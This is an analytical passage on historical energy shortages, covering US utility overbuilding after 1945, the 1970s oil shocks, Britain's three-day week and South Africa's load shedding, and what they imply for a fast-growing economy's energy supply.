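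Other fuels replaced coal slowly. Coal supplied more than 95% of Britain's energy in 1900, about 90% in 1950 and almost half in 1970, according to Our World in Data. Its share hardly changed in the first 50 years, long enough for two and a half doublings at Jevons's growth rate, or 50 in an economy that doubled every year. Such an economy would also replace its equipment much sooner, but Britain's shift away from coal is still weak evidence that a substitute would arrive in time.

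### American electricity after 1945

American utilities made the opposite mistake. They expected demand to keep doubling every decade, but its growth slowed. The growth rates in the table come from the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a chapter in a 1980s study of electricity and economic growth.

| Period | Growth in electricity use (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
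| 1940–50 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 1950–60 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 1960–73 | 6.7 | 11 |
| 1973–83 | 2.0 | 35 |

Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast electricity demand by extending the past trend, without considering economic growth or prices, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report on nuclear power for the US Congress. The chapter puts growth in demand at 7.1% a year up to 1972 and 2.6% afterwards. After ten years, a utility that planned for the first rate and got the second would have about 50% more capacity than it needed.

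Four changes slowed demand at about the same time.

Electricity prices fell for 40 years, then rose after 1973. Household electricity prices rose only 18% more than inflation in ten years, while heating oil and natural gas prices more than doubled. Electricity therefore became cheaper relative to other fuels, and the share of new single-family homes with electric heating rose from 28% in 1970 to half. Higher fuel prices cannot have reduced electricity demand as much as the oil price alone would suggest.

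Building larger power plants had stopped making electricity cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those finished in 1971, and coal plants about three times as much. Customers paid for these plants through higher prices.

Growth in electricity use per household slowed partly because ownership of some appliances neared saturation. The share of homes with a television, for example, rose from 13% to 90% in the 1950s, which left little room for further growth. Electricity use per household more than doubled in that decade, nearly doubled in the 1960s and rose by 28% in the 1970s. Many homes still had no air conditioning, so saturation was only part of the explanation. The National Academies chapter also cites better insulation and more efficient appliances.

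Electricity use grew about twice as fast as the economy before 1973, but only about as fast by the early 1980s. These ratios imply that economic growth fell from about 3.4% to 2% a year. If only the economy had slowed, electricity use would have grown by about 4% a year. If only the ratio had fallen, it would have grown by 3.4%. The slower economy and the lower ratio therefore contributed about equally to the slowdown in electricity use.

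Part of the slowdown in electricity growth was predictable, because electricity use rose almost linearly with economic output. Between 1947 and 1983, each additional dollar of output (at 1972 prices) went with about 2.1 additional kilowatt-hours. In the early years the economy used only about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per dollar on average, so electricity use grew three times as fast as output in percentage terms. By 1983 the average had risen to 1.57, and the same relationship implied growth only 1.35 times as fast. Although electricity use looked exponential when plotted against time, its percentage growth was bound to fall towards that of the economy.

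Many utilities were slow to accept that demand was growing less quickly. *Electric Utilities*, a chapter in the archives of President Gerald Ford, describes talk of power shortages when spare capacity far exceeded the recommended level. The reserve margin, which is capacity above peak demand, rose from 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37% because utilities kept finishing plants they had begun before the slowdown.

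By the end of 1982, US utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). They had already spent about $10 billion on those reactors, nearly 7% of their spending on power plants since 1972. Utilities blamed lower demand forecasts for about half the cancellations, trouble raising money for 44 and changing regulations for 37, often citing several reasons for the same reactor. Customers and taxpayers bore most of the cost.

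Finished but unneeded plants also cost money. A coalition of consumer and environmental groups that opposed building them estimated that they cost customers nationwide nearly $16 billion (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Some of the extra plants were still useful, and the Energy Information Administration thought that many cancelled reactors would have been worth completing because they would have replaced power from expensive oil and gas.

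Present forecasts of data-centre demand also extend a few years of fast growth, so they could also prove wrong. Ritchie, in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, examines a forecast that American electricity demand will grow 3.5% a year to 2040. That is about half the postwar rate, but the grid is now so much larger that the country would have to add 150 to 250 terawatt-hours a year, more than it has ever sustained.

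### The oil shocks of the 1970s

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. World oil supply fell by about 7%, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 temporarily cut world supply by a similar share. *Historical Oil Shocks* (Hamilton, 2010) lists the Iran–Iraq War, which began in 1980, as a further shock.

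After the first oil shock, American output fell in each of the first three quarters of 1974 and by more than 2% in the fourth, according to the Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1975). The lost oil alone can hardly explain such a large fall. If oil made up 2% of costs before the embargo, the production function used earlier for energy shortages implies that losing 7% of the oil reduces output by 0.15% when the elasticity of substitution is 1, and by 0.3% when it is 0.05. For output to fall by several per cent, oil and other inputs would have to be used in almost fixed proportions, or there would have to be some other cause.

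Economists still disagree about the other causes. Higher oil prices moved income from consumers to oil exporters, who did not spend all of it at once. Governments and central banks also restrained spending to fight inflation. At the time, the Bank of England blamed both more expensive oil and "widespread restrictive policies".

The best-known evidence that oil price rises cause recessions is how regularly recessions have followed them. Econbrowser's *Oil shocks and economic recessions* (2011) reports that all but one of the 11 American recessions since the Second World War came with a rise in the oil price, and that all but one of 12 episodes of rising oil prices came with a recession. Hamilton thinks this is too regular to be a coincidence. But the pattern alone doesn't show whether oil prices or monetary policy caused the recessions, because a long boom tends to raise both oil prices and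 interest rates. Research on production losses caused by events in the Middle East has found that they had little effect on American growth overall, though they mattered in some episodes.

The timing also suggests that oil was not the only cause in 1974. According to the Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1974), world demand had begun to weaken in the second half of 1973. In the quarter before the embargo, Japanese consumer prices were already 12.8% higher than a year earlier, and world prices of commodities other than oil rose by about 65% between 1972 and 1973. Governments would have had reason to restrain spending even without the embargo. After the second oil shock, the American central bank raised interest rates to record levels, which makes the effects of oil and of policies to restrain inflation even harder to separate.

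The oil shocks seem to have done real damage, but much less of it through a physical lack of fuel than the fall in output suggests. The shortage also changed the oil market permanently. Kemp, a Reuters columnist, points out that oil use grew more slowly afterwards while producers outside the OPEC cartel pumped more. OPEC's members had too much capacity until the 2000s.

### Britain's three-day week

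Britain had a second energy shortage that winter. Coal miners who wanted higher pay refused overtime from November 1973 and then went on strike. Coal production almost stopped between 10 February and 11 March 1974. To save fuel for power stations, the government restricted industry's use of energy from 17 December to 9 March. For most of that time, it limited many businesses to three days of electricity a week.

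If output had fallen in proportion to working days, those businesses would have lost 40% of it. Ministers expected a smaller but still severe loss. In February the government told Parliament that manufacturing output in January might have been 20 to 25% below normal, according to Hansard (1974), the record of debates. In March the new industry minister, Tony Benn, estimated the loss for the whole quarter at up to a fifth (Hansard, *three day working week*).

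The measured fall was much smaller. Industrial production in the first quarter was 6 to 7% lower than in the previous one, and national output was about 3.5% lower. The Bank of England warned that some of these figures recorded deliveries instead of production, so they counted goods sold from stock as output. After correcting for this, it estimated that output fell by about 8% in industry and not much more than 4% in the whole economy. The restrictions were in force for about three-quarters of the period, so industry probably lost 10 or 11% of its output while they lasted.

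Companies reorganised their work, and the government relaxed some of the rules. Industrial production rose by about 2% in February, although coal mining stopped almost completely that month. Industrial production rose again in March, after the restrictions ended, and coal production was almost back to normal by the end of the month. Output recovered with supply, so by that test energy was clearly the bottleneck.

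Companies got through Britain's three-day week partly by using up stocks of finished goods and components, so it does not show that the country could have run that way for years. Some companies then had trouble restarting because they lacked parts. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1974) for the third quarter found that the second-quarter rise in output had barely reversed the earlier fall. By then weak demand was also holding the economy back.

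### South Africa's power cuts

South Africa's shortage lasted far longer, coming and going for more than 17 years. From late 2007 the state power company, Eskom, repeatedly cut off districts in turn because it could not meet demand, a practice known as load shedding. In 2023, the worst year, there were cuts on more than 300 days. That January, the central bank estimated that the cuts would take as much as two percentage points off economic growth in a year when the economy was expected to grow by less than 1%.

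The government had warned in a 1998 policy paper that Eskom would run out of spare capacity by about 2007, but it then kept Eskom from building new plants in the hope that private companies would build them. The companies had little reason to, because regulated electricity prices were too low to pay for a new plant. When Eskom finally began two very large coal plants, Medupi and Kusile, design faults and mismanagement delayed them by years. Meanwhile, its older plants broke down more and more often.

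Repairs did much to end the power cuts. The average capacity lost to breakdowns fell from 16.2 gigawatts three years ago to 9.1 gigawatts now, according to *Eskom turns to sustaining gains* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews. Eskom reports 6.9 gigawatts of capacity above current demand. Without the 7.1 gigawatts recovered by reducing breakdowns, South Africa would still be slightly short of power, even with its new plants.

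By 30 November 2026 Eskom had gone more than 560 days without load shedding, so the last cuts were in May 2025. SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026) puts plant availability at 68%, the highest in six years, which still leaves almost a third of capacity out of service on average. Spending on diesel for emergency generators has fallen by 78% in a year. These are Eskom's own figures, but it could not easily hide a continuing power shortage.

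Eskom still cuts power in areas where illegal connections overload its local network equipment. The cuts affect about 103,000 customers, down from 1.69 million, according to SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026), and Eskom aims to end them by 2027.

A large power surplus 18 months after the last cuts also suggests that lack of power was not the only thing slowing South Africa's growth. If factories had been waiting for electricity, they should be using more of it by now. Some may have closed or moved abroad during the shortage, and many homes and businesses bought their own solar panels. A long shortage can reduce demand permanently, which makes it hard to measure how much growth was lost.

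### Why some shortages lasted and others ended

Britain's three-day week ended within three months because the mines and power stations were intact and a pay settlement was enough to restart them. South Africa had plenty of coal, a well-understood technology and nine years' warning, but it took more than 17 years to end its power shortage. This was mostly because of decisions about who could build power stations, what they could charge and how well they maintained their plants.

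Higher oil prices led drivers and factories to use less oil and made new oilfields worth developing, much as high gas prices helped Germany adjust in 2022. By contrast, electricity prices in South Africa were too low to attract private power plants, and price caps in China led generators to shut down existing plants. High prices relieve shortages slowly when alternatives take years to build, and they can harm the economy in the meantime, as in the recessions of the 1970s.

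A substitute shortens a shortage only if its supply can grow quickly enough. Germany found other suppliers of gas within months, while Britain took most of a century to replace coal.

Fast growth also makes building too little capacity a worse mistake than building too much. In 1982 American utilities had a reserve margin of 33%, compared with 21% nine years earlier. If they had built nothing more, the margin would have returned to 21% in almost four years with demand growing at 2.6% a year, or in seven weeks with demand doubling every year. Overbuilding on that scale would hardly matter in an economy growing that fast, as long as the growth continued, while a delay like South Africa's would stop growth almost at once.
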